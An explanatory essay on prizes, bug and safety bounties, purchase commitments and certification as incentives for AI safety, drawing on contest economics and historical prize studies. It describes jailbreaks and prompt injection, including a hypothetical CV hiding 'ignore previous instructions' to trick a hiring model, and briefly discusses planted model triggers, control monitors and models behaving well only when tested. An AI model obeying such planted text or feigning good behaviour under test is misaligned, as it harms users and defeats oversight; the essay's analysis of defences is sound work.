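# Prizes, awards and bounties as incentives for AI safety work

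## What are safety rewards, and whose behaviour are they meant to change?

Safety rewards are payments, purchase promises and marks of approval that governments, philanthropists and companies offer for results that make artificial intelligence (AI) less dangerous. A foundation might offer a cash prize for solving a research problem, or an AI company might pay outsiders who report flaws in its product. A government can promise to buy a protective technology that does not yet exist, and an inspection body can certify a company whose practices meet a published standard. Sponsors used such rewards for spacecraft, vaccines and software long before they used them for AI. In 2023 several leading AI companies promised the White House that they would set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report weaknesses in their systems, as quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary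 Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

People respond to these offers. By March 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had rewarded people for finding 409 security flaws in its products over about three years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The count doesn't show whether OpenAI builds or releases its models any differently as a result.

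### The systems and their weaknesses

Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to perform tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. Developers add safeguards, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as protective measures intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Examples include training a model to refuse questions about building weapons and using a filter to check its answers.

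A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a system's safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a wide range of requests the safeguards should block, so it is far more useful to an attacker than a trick that succeeds once. The user is the attacker in both cases but the victim in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or other material the system will read, and the system follows them against the user's wishes. This weakness comes from how language models work. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model only predicts the next token, a small unit of text, from all the text so far. It has no internal way to separate the developer's instructions from the contents of a stranger's document.

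Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Companies use both their own staff and outsiders to do it.

### Paying for effort and paying for results

Push funding, such as a research grant, pays for effort in advance, while pull funding, such as a prize, pays only when somebody delivers a stated result. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference as one of who bears the risk. The funder loses its money if a grant-holder fails, but competitors who fail to win a prize lose what they themselves spent, so they have a stronger reason to work hard and to stay out of contests that look hopeless.

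Pull funding requires competitors to finance their work until the payment arrives, which can shut out capable people without capital. It also requires the funder to define success in advance. Clancy and colleagues use AI as an example of how difficult this can be, since a policymaker may know that AI systems pose risks but be unable to specify what a verifiably safe system would look like. A sponsor in that position can still reward something narrower, such as proof of a particular flaw. The economist Christopher Snyder, who helped create a well-known vaccine purchase promise, has written that pull funding should supplement push funding, not replace it (quoted in Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market*).

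### The main rewards

An inducement prize has a goal and rules that the sponsor announces before the work begins. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach an altitude of 100 kilometres twice in two weeks. Other inducement prizes reward the best performance in a contest, such as the $2 million that the US defence research agency DARPA gave to the fastest driverless vehicle over a desert course. A recognition prize, such as a Nobel, is awarded afterwards, for work that nobody did to meet the prize's terms. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022) rightly treats the two separately. A recognition prize can draw attention to a subject or make it prestigious, but it does not promise a reward for a stated result, so it is not pull funding in the strict sense.

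A bug bounty is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its systems. A safety bounty extends this offer to people who show that an AI system can be made to cause harm, even where there is no ordinary software flaw. OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty in March to run alongside its security bounty. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward in a private programme to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards.

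An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a set amount of a future product that meets a stated standard. In the best-known case, funders set aside $1.5 billion to subsidise purchases of pneumococcal vaccine. Kudymowa and colleagues point out that a prize typically pays a lump sum while a commitment pays per unit. A prize winner can be paid for a prototype and stop there, but a supplier under a commitment earns nothing until it delivers the product.

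In certification, an outside body finds that a product or organisation meets a published standard. This is narrower than an audit, which is a formal review of compliance that a company may also conduct itself. A certificate usually comes with no money. Its value depends on whether customers, insurers or regulators treat the holder better than a firm without one.

The usual arrangements look like this, though individual programmes depart from them:

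| Reward | Who pays | Who can earn it | What triggers payment | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement prize | A government, foundation or company | Anyone the rules admit | Reaching the target or beating the other entrants | A panel or test that the sponsor chose beforehand |
| Recognition prize | A foundation or learned society | People with past achievements | Selection after the work is complete | A jury |
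| Bug bounty | The organisation that runs the system | Outside security researchers | A valid and new report of a security flaw | The organisation's staff, sometimes with a contractor |
| Safety bounty | Usually the AI developer | Outside researchers, sometimes by invitation only | A demonstration of harmful behaviour within the programme's scope | Usually the developer's staff |
| Advance market commitment | A government or group of donors | Firms that can supply the product | Delivery of units that meet the standard | A body that checks the product against the standard |
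| Certification | The developer pays the assessor; customers and regulators supply the reward | The developer | Passing an assessment | The outside body |

In the bounty rows, the company that pays also judges the reports, which concern faults in its own product. Its staff triage them, deciding which are valid, new and serious. Clancy and colleagues warn that when terms are vague, any sponsor can save money by claiming that the work fell short, and people who expect this will put in less effort. Precise terms help. For example, OpenAI requires a prompt injection attack to work at least half the time, which researchers can test before submitting a report.

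### Why a developer may spend too little on safety

Safety rewards are needed largely because developers do not earn the full value to society of making their models safer. This is partly because much of the harm from unsafe models falls on people who neither make nor buy them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of sexual images made of a person without consent. The price of the product does not include the harm to that person.

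A developer may earn too little from preventing harm, even when the harm falls on its paying customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice. The agencies bear the cost of these accidents. The supplier chooses its safety spending before it bargains over its fee, so some of the gain from a safer model goes to the agencies, and the supplier may spend less than would be best for the industry. The agencies, by contrast, generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, because lower accident costs help each one compete. The market therefore supplies some safety, but the paper covers only lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, and the result does not carry over to catastrophes.

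Customers also have trouble judging how safe a model is. Developers keep private much of what they know about problems in training and results on internal tests, and published scores are a poor substitute. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. A buyer comparing those scores would have had no reason to pay extra for the more reliable models.

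Rivals also put pressure on AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition acknowledging that no company was in a position to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories have seen this pressure at first hand, but it is also convenient for a company's staff to blame competitors. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were lagging in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that players also reacted to their opponent's last move, though boards of directors may behave differently from people playing a game.

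*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the pressure on companies to race. The prize in the title is commercial leadership, not a safety award. Three companies each decide how much computing power to use to make their models more capable. Going slower lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period, but a company counts only its own share of the hazard it adds, and delay may hand the lead to a competitor. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would cut the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and the sharing of the hazard would lead a company to refuse a month of delay only if it cut the hazard by 0.0075 or less, so the fear of losing the lead must account for the rest of the company's reluctance to slow down.

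Gan chose the strength of that fear to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so the split illustrates a mechanism rather than measuring real firms. In a variation more relevant to safety rewards, every company raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power while the race continues, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. A shared rule on pace lowers it to 4.1 percent. The inputs are hypothetical, but if the real proportions are similar, a reward that adds safety work without changing the incentive to hurry will leave most of the danger in place.

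### Outside researchers and developers

Most prizes and bounties pay outside researchers. They make it worthwhile for security specialists and academics to look for flaws, and they can give a developer new information. They do not change what the developer earns from a cautious release or loses from a late one. An outsider's discovery may still push a developer to act if customers or regulators hear of it, but the pressure then comes from them rather than from the bounty. Purchase promises and certificates give the developer itself, or a firm that supplies it with safety technology, a financial reason to make a safer product.

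The two targets are easy to confuse. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores companies on the bounty promise by checking whether each has established a bounty, contest or prize for reporting weaknesses, and whether it covers the company's flagship system. That is a fair reading of the promise, but a company could meet the criterion without answering any of the reports.

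### From the reward to less harm

For a reward to make AI safer, several things have to happen in turn:

1. People take part.
2. They find or build something.
3. The developer fixes the flaw or adopts the invention.
4. The developer changes its design or release decisions.
5. Harm falls.

Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next, as an example adapted from David C's article shows. A recruiter uses a language model to score job applications, and an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Suppose the tool's developer runs a safety bounty, which is not part of the article's example.

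A researcher reads the terms and decides the reward is worth a few evenings (step one). She plants the hidden line in a test CV, finds that the tool recommends her most of the time, and submits a report, which passes triage (step two). The developer pays her and adds a filter that rejects any CV containing the words "ignore previous instructions". Her attack no longer works, so the developer has reached step three, and many bounty programmes would count this as a success.

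This kind of filter is a rather weak defence, and David C warns against it because an attacker can rephrase the instruction in endless ways. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form is run as a database command. Programmers can remove the cause of that problem by using queries that keep commands and data separate. But language models don't separate the two, and David C thinks it quite possible that they never will.

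Step four would therefore look different. The developer might rebuild the tool so that the model, while reading a stranger's document, can do no more than the stranger could, and leave approvals to a person or to ordinary software. Or it might decide that a language model is unsuitable for this job and not release the tool. The evidence for step five would have to come from the hiring process, as a drop in the number of unsuitable candidates who get through by trickery. A drop in bounty reports would not be enough, since researchers may have lost interest.

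Each step also raises the question of additionality, the part of a result that would not have happened without the reward. If a bounty brings in ten serious flaws and the company's own red team would have found seven of them in the same month, the company has paid for ten but the additionality is three. Clancy and colleagues make the same point about research funding, where a prize adds little if existing grants already pay for ample effort toward the goal. Additionality is harder to judge later in the chain, because developers change course for many reasons. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). This is a step-four decision, and a sacrifice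 in a close race. Amodei presented it as the company's own initiative, but if a large safety prize had been running that autumn, its sponsors might well have claimed some of the credit.

Measuring the effect of a reward requires a comparison with what happened, or would have happened, without it. Such comparisons are rare even outside AI. Kudymowa and colleagues searched the literature on inducement prizes in 2022 and found only one study that tried to establish a causal effect on innovation output.

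## When should a reward work better than a grant?

There is little causal evidence about prizes, so a sponsor choosing between a prize and a grant has to rely heavily on theory. Economists developed much of that theory while studying lobbyists and schoolteachers. According to the theory, prizes have a real advantage over grants, but under conditions that a lot of AI safety work does not meet.

### The case for paying afterwards

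Suppose twenty teams each ask a foundation for $50,000 to build a device that detects tampering with AI chips. One team has an approach that will work, and its unpublished experiments give it reason to think so, but the foundation can't tell which team this is. If the foundation funds five teams at random, it spends $250,000 and has a one-in-four chance of backing the right one. If it instead offers a $250,000 prize for a working device, the team with the good approach has a strong reason to enter, teams with weak ideas have reason to stay out, and the foundation keeps its money if every team fails.

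In *AI safety prizes*, a July 2026 post, Delaney argues that safety researchers often know things about their own chances that they cannot credibly convey to a funder, and that a prize lets them act on what they know. Delaney thinks a prize suits a problem when the goal is clear but the route is not, when nobody can predict the winner, and when judges can easily check a solution. The sponsor should also want publicity, since fame can draw out more effort than the cash alone. Prizes are therefore a poor fit for sensitive subjects, which surely include methods for defeating a model's biological safeguards. Entrants must also be able to pay for their own work and to lose what they spend.

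The chip example overstates the case for prizes. It assumes that teams judge their own chances correctly, but overconfident teams would also enter and waste their time. It also leaves out the possibility, which Delaney concedes in a note, that a prize rewards work that would have been done anyway.

Some of Delaney's arguments apply especially to philanthropists whose money comes from AI. A funder with fast-growing investments can leave the prize money invested until somebody wins, and Delaney thinks its value could easily more than double in that time. By then AI systems may be able to help judge the entries, which would spare experts from reading grant applications now. Researchers who are wary of taking money from AI company staff might also accept it from a prize with clear criteria and independent judges.

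A reader replying to the post objects to the investment argument because entrants can invest too. If everyone can double their money in a year, £1 million today is worth as much to an entrant as £2 million next year, so the funder has to double the prize and gains nothing by waiting. The funder saves money only if entrants have worse uses for it than the funder does.

A prize should also be compared with the grants it would displace. *pulling on ai safety with money*, an essay on what the OpenAI Foundation should do, argues that nearly all philanthropic money is push funding, such as grants, and that pull funding for AI safety, such as prizes, deserves far more discussion. But its author is unsure how much good an extra dollar of push funding does in AI safety, and acknowledges that the case for pull funding depends on the answer.

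### How much effort a contest buys

Economists often analyse contests with a model that Gordon Tullock set out in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), a paper about lobbying. Each entrant's chance of winning equals her share of everyone's total effort, measured in dollars. If she spends x and her rivals together spend Y, she wins the prize V with probability x/(x + Y), so she expects to gain

xV/(x + Y) − x.

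She keeps spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to her expected winnings, which happens when YV/(x + Y)² = 1. If there are n identical entrants, Y is (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

x = (n − 1)V/n².

Each entrant wins with probability 1/n, so each expects to gain V/n − (n − 1)V/n², which comes to V/n². A prize of $100,000 produces these figures:

| Entrants | Each spends | All spend together | Each expects to gain |
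|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 4 | $18,750 | $75,000 | $6,250 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 | $1,000 |

Each entrant does much less in a field of ten than in a field of two, although total effort goes up. With n entrants and a prize worth V, the total is (n − 1)V/n, which is always less than V. In this model, a prize never produces more effort than a conscientious grant-holder would put in for a grant of the same size. Any advantage of a prize must come from who does the work and which ideas they try. When entrants together spend more than the prize is worth, as they have in some famous contests, they presumably want something besides the money or overestimate their chances.

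The last row also shows why risk matters. An entrant in a field of ten has a nine in ten chance of losing $9,000 and a one in ten chance of gaining $91,000. The average gain of $1,000 might satisfy a company that enters many contests, but a doctoral student would probably decline to enter.

A fixed cost of entry limits the field further. Suppose every entrant must spend $5,000 on computing equipment and learning the rules before her work counts. People will enter only while V/n² is at least $5,000. With four entrants, each expects to gain $6,250, or $1,250 after the fixed cost. A fifth would lower the expected gain to $4,000, which is less than the fixed cost, so only four people enter.

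In general, the largest field is the square root of the ratio of the prize, V, to the fixed cost of entry, so a sponsor who wants twice as many entrants must offer four times the prize. To attract eight people instead of four, the sponsor in this example would have to raise the prize from $100,000 to $320,000. It could instead keep the prize at $100,000 and give each of the eight about $3,440 towards the cost of entry, or $27,500 in all. The larger prize would draw more work from each entrant, but if the sponsor mainly wants more people to try, the subsidy is far cheaper. However, the subsidy is push funding, so the sponsor would need some way to turn down people who would take the money and do nothing. Delaney also suggests combining push and pull funding for innovators who are too poor or too cautious to chase a prize.

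This arithmetic fits a comment by Austin on OscarD's *AI safety prizes* (2026), the copy of the post that Delaney put on the Effective Altruism Forum. Austin thinks that enthusiasts for prizes overrate a large pot of money and underrate finding entrants, giving them quick feedback and making it easy to take part. The evidence is Austin's impression that a blog's book review contest produced better writing than some very well-paid essay prizes. This is weak evidence, but the model gives a reason to expect a similar result.

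### When more entrants help

The model so far treats ten people each doing a tenth of the work as equivalent to one person doing all of it, which is a bad description of a problem nobody knows how to solve. Suppose each entrant tries a different approach, and each approach has an independent 10 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is 19 percent with two entrants and 65 percent with ten. The sponsor needs only one success, so it may accept less effort from each person in return for more attempts.

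*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analysed 9,661 software contests and found that extra competitors reduced effort but raised the chance of an exceptional solution. The drop in effort was the larger effect for fairly predictable problems, but the better chance of an exceptional solution outweighed it when problems were highly uncertain.

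The gain depends on entrants trying different things. If all ten choose the same approach, the chance of success stays at 10 percent. A contest can make this more likely, because rivals have a reason to hide their early results and failures from one another. Delaney expects teams to waste effort repeating steps others have already completed, and proposes smaller prizes along the way for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the winners share them. Repetition is less wasteful in software security, where finding a flaw early has value of its own because an attacker may be hunting for it too.

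### Work that the prize does not measure

A sponsor who pays for results has to measure them, and tying pay to those measurements can do harm even when nobody cheats. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) study a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of their examples, tests measure basic skills much better than curiosity, so a school that ties much of a teacher's pay to test scores gives the teacher a reason to neglect curiosity.

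The teacher's time is limited, so when one task pays more, she gives up more pay for each hour she spends on the other. In the simplest version of the model, the worker cares only about her total hours and puts all of them into whichever task pays more. An employer who needs both tasks but can measure only one may then do best to pay a flat salary. This assumes that the worker will do a reasonable amount of each task without a bonus, out of interest or professional pride, and that the tasks compete for her time. If doing one made the other easier, paying for the measured task would help both.

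A safety benchmark, a standard set of tests that yields a score, can cause the same trouble. In one hypothetical case, the benchmark is 500 published requests for help with weapons, and the score is the percentage that a model refuses. A developer's safety team has ten weeks before release. Left to its own judgement, it would spend five weeks on requests like those in the benchmark and five looking for attacks that nobody has listed. Each week spent on the benchmark adds two points to the score.

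Now a sponsor offers the team $20,000 for each point it adds to its benchmark score. A week on the benchmark earns $40,000 and a week on unlisted attacks earns nothing, so the team spends all ten weeks on the benchmark. The score rises by 20 points instead of 10, but nobody has looked for unlisted attacks, and the model may well be more dangerous than it would have been without the reward.

This differs from gaming the benchmark, for example by training the model on the 500 requests until it refuses anything that resembles them. Delaney warns that people will exploit a badly written win condition, and that even a well-written one may draw researchers away from more important work. Keeping the test questions secret helps against gaming, but it doesn't restore the five weeks that the team no longer spends on unlisted attacks. To restore that time, the sponsor has to measure more of what it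 cares about or pay less for the part it can measure.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing the jobs, so that some people do the measurable work for strong rewards while others do the rest on salary. Bounties for outsiders come close to this arrangement. An outside researcher who attacks a model in her spare time has no responsibility for the developer's other safety work, so a bounty cannot distract her from it, though it might distract her from her own research. A reward for the developer's own score can distract the developer from that other work, but rewards paid to the developer also most directly affect what it builds.

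### People who would have helped for nothing

Holmström and Milgrom's flat salary works only if people care about the job for its own sake, and a reward might weaken that motive. Economists and psychologists call this crowding out. The best-known case comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten day-care centres in Israel. Six of them began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections there roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt an obligation to the staff, but came to see lateness as a service they could buy.

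Rewards can have a similar effect when they are too small to be worth working for. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), the same two economists gave students a 50-question test. Students with no payment per answer got 28.4 questions right on average, while those paid a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer got 23.1. A full shekel per correct answer raised the average to 34.7, and three shekels did no better.

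Studies of blood donation have had more mixed results. Mellström and Johannesson (2008), in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, asked Swedish students to take the health examination needed to become donors. An offer of 50 kronor cut the share of women who agreed from 52 to 30 percent, but made no significant difference among men. When the students could give the money to charity instead, 53 percent of women agreed. But Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2013), in *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations*, reviewed incentives that blood services had tried and found that 18 of the 19 increased donations.

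Crowding out is real but far from universal, and none of these experiments involved people who work on AI safety. There is some reason to expect it among them, since many took up the subject out of concern and some security researchers report flaws without asking for anything. A sponsor that wants their help would do well to avoid token payments and to let winners give the money to charity. Prestige may also be a safer reward than cash. In the forum comments, Austin proposes a kind of Nobel for AI safety, in which a trusted panel would choose the year's best work and prize money would be optional. Chris Leong replies that money can help a new prize gain prestige.

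### Writing the terms for alignment

Like Clancy and colleagues, Delaney has doubts about defining success in advance, and is pessimistic about specifying a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it, in enough detail for a technical prize. Hardware looks better suited to prizes, because a device that lets outsiders verify how a data centre uses its chips can have a technical specification. A sponsor could pay for a working prototype or promise to buy a set number of units. Delaney considers AI policy the least suitable, because judging whether a policy idea is good is harder than coming up with it.

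The pessimism seems right for alignment as a whole. The goal is a model that behaves well in situations its testers did not think of, including those where it could gain by behaving badly. A model that behaves well only when tested could get the same scores as one that shares its developer's aims, so no list of test results can serve as the criterion for awarding the prize.

Pessimism about prizes for alignment should not extend to every narrow part of it. Delaney mentions a $50,000 competition by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who gave a model a hidden trigger and challenged people to find it. Delaney classes this as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, but finding behaviour that a model conceals is surely part of alignment too. Judging was easy because the sponsors had planted the answer. However, a planted trigger may not resemble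 the problems that arise in ordinary training, and a method that finds one may miss the other. Delaney also points out that research fashions change quickly, so a prize for a particular technique may look irrelevant within a year.

AI control, which tries to get safe work out of a model that may be hostile, falls somewhere in between. Delaney sketches a contest in which entrants build a supervisor from a weak model. Within a fixed computing budget, the supervisor has to catch malicious actions by a stronger model that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave. This specification is nearly usable, but it would also need a limit on false alarms, because otherwise a supervisor that flagged every action would win.

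For everything else, the sponsor can rely on judgement. Delaney considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, paid when a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees with high certainty that someone has solved alignment. But progress will probably come in small steps, so Delaney doubts that one large prize is the best approach. Annual prizes for the best paper would reward those steps, but they would also take up expert judges' time, and entrants might learn to write what the judges like.

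One reader of the original post responds by proposing a prize with no specified target. Under this "Rolling Hindsight" scheme, a jury would award $10 million to whoever did most to make things go well in a given year, and nine more juries would each do the same for that year, at yearly intervals. Judging each of ten years ten times would cost $1 billion. Later juries would know more about what had mattered, and no single jury's taste would decide the outcome. But a researcher choosing a project today would have to guess what a jury will value ten years from now, a much weaker guide than a specified target. The reader accepts that the scheme's success depends almost entirely on choosing the juries and getting them to describe in advance what they would count.

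A sponsor could also pay for a safeguard only if it survives a fixed period in which other people try to break it. Nobody has to describe the solution beforehand. But survival shows only that these attackers failed in the time they had, and a more capable attacker might succeed soon after the sponsor pays.

### The Clay Institute and the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics already has prizes with a survival test, and in November 2026 one of them met a case that its rules had not foreseen. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the solution to each of seven problems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with an unreleased version of the company's Claude model, as Forshaw (2026) reports in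 *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

The proof is about 17 million lines of code in a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the Lean proof checker, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its mathematics library, endorsed the result, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Even with such fast verification, the institute has not decided whether to pay.

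Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution can win only after a refereed outlet publishes it, mathematicians examine it for at least two years, and it gains general acceptance. The institute may then appoint a committee to study it in detail. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Alpöge put the proof on his own website instead of writing a conventional paper. Even if a journal published it tomorrow, the earliest award would come at the end of 2028, unless the institute used its power to change the rules.

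Assigning credit is also difficult. The rules allow an award to go to one solver or several, and the institute may include the author of earlier published work that the solution depends on. The rules do not mention machines, but Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The institute responded on 4 December. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), it acknowledges that it devised the rules when formal proof checking was far less developed, but it stands by their underlying principles of correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. It looks forward to a struggle for "rigorous human understanding" of the result and announces no decision about the money. Forshaw quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying "We haven't decided". In September, after an announcement that somebody had settled its problem about the motion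 of fluids, the institute had similarly called the evaluation process "deliberately unhurried" in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026).

The institute probably loses little by being this patient. It created the prizes to draw public attention to deep problems and to recognise historic achievements, and probably few people have worked on the Riemann hypothesis mainly for the money. A safety sponsor that wants people to finance a year of their own work is in a weaker position. The institute can also interpret its rules as it likes, refuse a prize without giving reasons and keep its deliberations secret for fifty years. Entrants would have good reason to distrust an AI company that claimed the same powers over reports about its own product.

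Rigid terms carry the opposite risk. If the rules had promised $1 million for the first computer-checked proof, the institute would have owed the money within days, for a result that mathematicians do not yet understand. That could be a bad bargain, depending on what the sponsor wants. A sponsor who needs to know that a monitoring chip leaks no secrets could accept a proof that no human can read, as long as people had checked that it proved the right statement. But a sponsor who wants to learn why a model deceives its users would need an explanation that people can understand.

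## Did past innovation prizes produce anything that would not have happened anyway?

Advocates of prizes often cite the longitude prize. In 1714 the British government offered up to £20,000 for a way to measure a ship's longitude at sea, and the clockmaker John Harrison eventually built a timekeeper that could do it. *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026), a guide from Challenge Works, which runs prize competitions, credits the prize with spurring "critical advances in naval navigation".

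The longitude prize may have produced a solution that would not have happened anyway, but its history can't establish that. Harrison solved the longitude problem in the 1750s after decades of work, but a bitter dispute over the terms delayed part of his payment until 1773 (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas 2011, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*). Navies and merchants badly wanted accurate navigation, and nobody knows when they would have got it if Parliament had offered nothing. *Prestige and Profit* (Khan 2017) cites a study by Burton and Nicholas that found little relationship between the longitude payments and either patenting or the entry of new firms.

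Success stories also come from a biased sample, since people write more about prizes that somebody won. And sponsors tend to choose fields that are already advancing. In 1876 a representative of the Royal Agricultural Society of England saw at an exhibition in Philadelphia that the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick's harvesting machines could now bind cut grain automatically. The society then offered a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine. Its judges thought no machine good enough in 1877, and in 1878 they gave the medal to an improved McCormick model. McCormick already had a machine that bound sheaves before the society offered the medal, but a list of the society's prizes and winners would not show this. The medal may have hastened the last improvements, but it is unclear by how much.

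### A society that rotated its prizes

The same society's records allow a much better test. Brunt and colleagues used them to collect data on 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards at its shows between 1839 and 1939. Each year the society announced the prizes for the next year's show, and its engineers tested the machines entered. At the plough trials, for example, they measured how hard the horses had to pull.

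Brunt and colleagues sorted the entries and Britain's patents into categories such as ploughs and harvesting machinery. They then tested whether a category attracted more entries and patents in years when the society offered more prizes for it, allowing for nationwide changes from year to year and each category's own trend.

This comparison alone would not deal with cases like the sheaf binder. If the society offered medals for harvesting machines just when those machines were about to improve anyway, patents would rise along with the medals, and the medals would seem to have caused the increase. But between 1856 and 1872 the society had too many entries to test everything each year, so it rotated its prizes on a fixed three-year cycle. The cycle went from implements for tillage and drainage to machines for cultivating and harvesting crops, then to machines for preparing crops for market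 and food for cattle. The society set this order in 1855, so it could not have been reacting to what inventors were doing in the 1860s.

The table shows the estimated effect of each change in the prizes offered. Renewed patents are those whose owners paid £50 to keep them in force beyond the third year, a sign that the patents were worth something.

| Change in the prizes on offer | Entries, 1856–72 | All patents, 1839–1939 | All patents, 1856–72 | Renewed patents, 1856–72 |
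|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much prize money | up 12% | no clear effect | up less than 1% | no clear effect |
| One more medal of any kind | no clear effect | no clear effect | up 8% | up 18% |
| One more gold medal | up 144% | no clear effect | up 16% | up 23% |

Some of these figures are fragile. When Brunt and colleagues account for both prize money and medals, the gold medal's effect on all patents falls to 12 percent but remains statistically significant, while its effect on renewed patents is no longer significant. The society offered only 16 gold medals in the century, so the estimates for the rotation years are based on very few medals.

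Patents also responded only during the rotation, which is odd. If the society had been choosing fields that were already fashionable in other years, the estimates for the whole century should be too high, yet they are close to zero. Brunt and colleagues suggest that the rotation worked better because it gave inventors longer notice. That is plausible, but an inventor who knew that ploughs would be eligible again in two years also had a reason to hold back a new plough until then, which would produce a burst of patents in the prize year without any additional ploughs. Brunt and colleagues concede this, and also that inventors may have patented more of what they had already made, to protect it from rivals who would see it at the show. However, inventors patented fewer than a fifth of the machines they entered, so patent counts would miss most of whatever else the prizes encouraged.

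A prize can also raise invention in one field by drawing inventors from another. Brunt and colleagues found 454 people who entered more than once during the rotation. Of these, 95 changed category, and the prizes on offer made no significant difference to the odds of a change. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the competitions, perhaps because they learned from the prize list what farmers needed. The working paper concludes that redirected effort cannot explain the increase, but the abstract of the published article, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), attributes part of it to redirected effort.

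Medals probably did better than cash because the cash was small. The average cash prize was about a third of the sale price of one winning machine, and in 1848 the manufacturers complained that even winners did not recover their expenses. Over the whole century, doubling the number of cash prizes raised entries by 23 percent, while raising their average value reduced entries slightly. Entrants evidently wanted to say they had won. Farmers could not easily tell a good reaper from a bad one, but the society's engineers could, and manufacturers could print the engineers' verdict in their advertisements. The medal therefore worked more like a certificate than a payment, and it would have been worth much less to somebody with nothing to sell.

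### Inventions that bypassed the prizes

Inventors at the agricultural shows could win a prize and hold a patent on the same machine. The Royal Society of Arts in London, however, spent its first several decades refusing prizes to patented inventions and making winners give up any claim to a patent.

Khan examined a random sample of about 2,500 awards that the Society of Arts made from 1754 to 1850. Only 14.8 percent went to things that could have been patented, and even in manufacturing the share was only 37.3 percent. The carpenter John Morris gave up an award of twenty guineas for improved window shutters so that he could patent them. Bryan Donkin, a vice president of the society, won two of its gold medals for minor machines but patented his major discoveries in printing and textiles. After Samuel Clegg patented a very profitable gas meter in 1815, the society gave a gold medal for a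 small improvement to it.

Khan describes this as adverse selection: people with valuable inventions took them to the market, and the prizes attracted much of what was left. The society's committees were also poor at guessing what industry needed. In 1795 they were still offering premiums for spinning wheels, decades after spinning was mechanized. In Khan's regressions, gold and silver medals tended to go to fields that accumulated fewer patents by 1890, the opposite of what one would expect if the medals had identified or started important lines of invention.

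This last result is a correlation, and Khan accepts that it could have other explanations. The society gave more than half of its prize money before 1783 to the "polite arts", mainly painting and drawing, which would not have led to many patents in any case. So the study is better evidence about who takes part in prizes than about what Britain would have invented without them.

The evidence on the Royal Society of Arts need not contradict the findings on agricultural machinery. The agricultural society's medals added to what an inventor could earn from a patent, while the Royal Society of Arts asked inventors to give up the patent, which was a bad deal for the best of them. An AI company would face a similar choice if a prize required it to publish the details of a safety technique that also makes its product more attractive. The problem is smaller for work that has no market. Khan notes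 that the Royal Society of Arts's successes were typically in subjects that could not be patented, and gives the example of Henry Greathead, a lifeboat builder who received a medal and cash in 1802.

### Prizes for work already done

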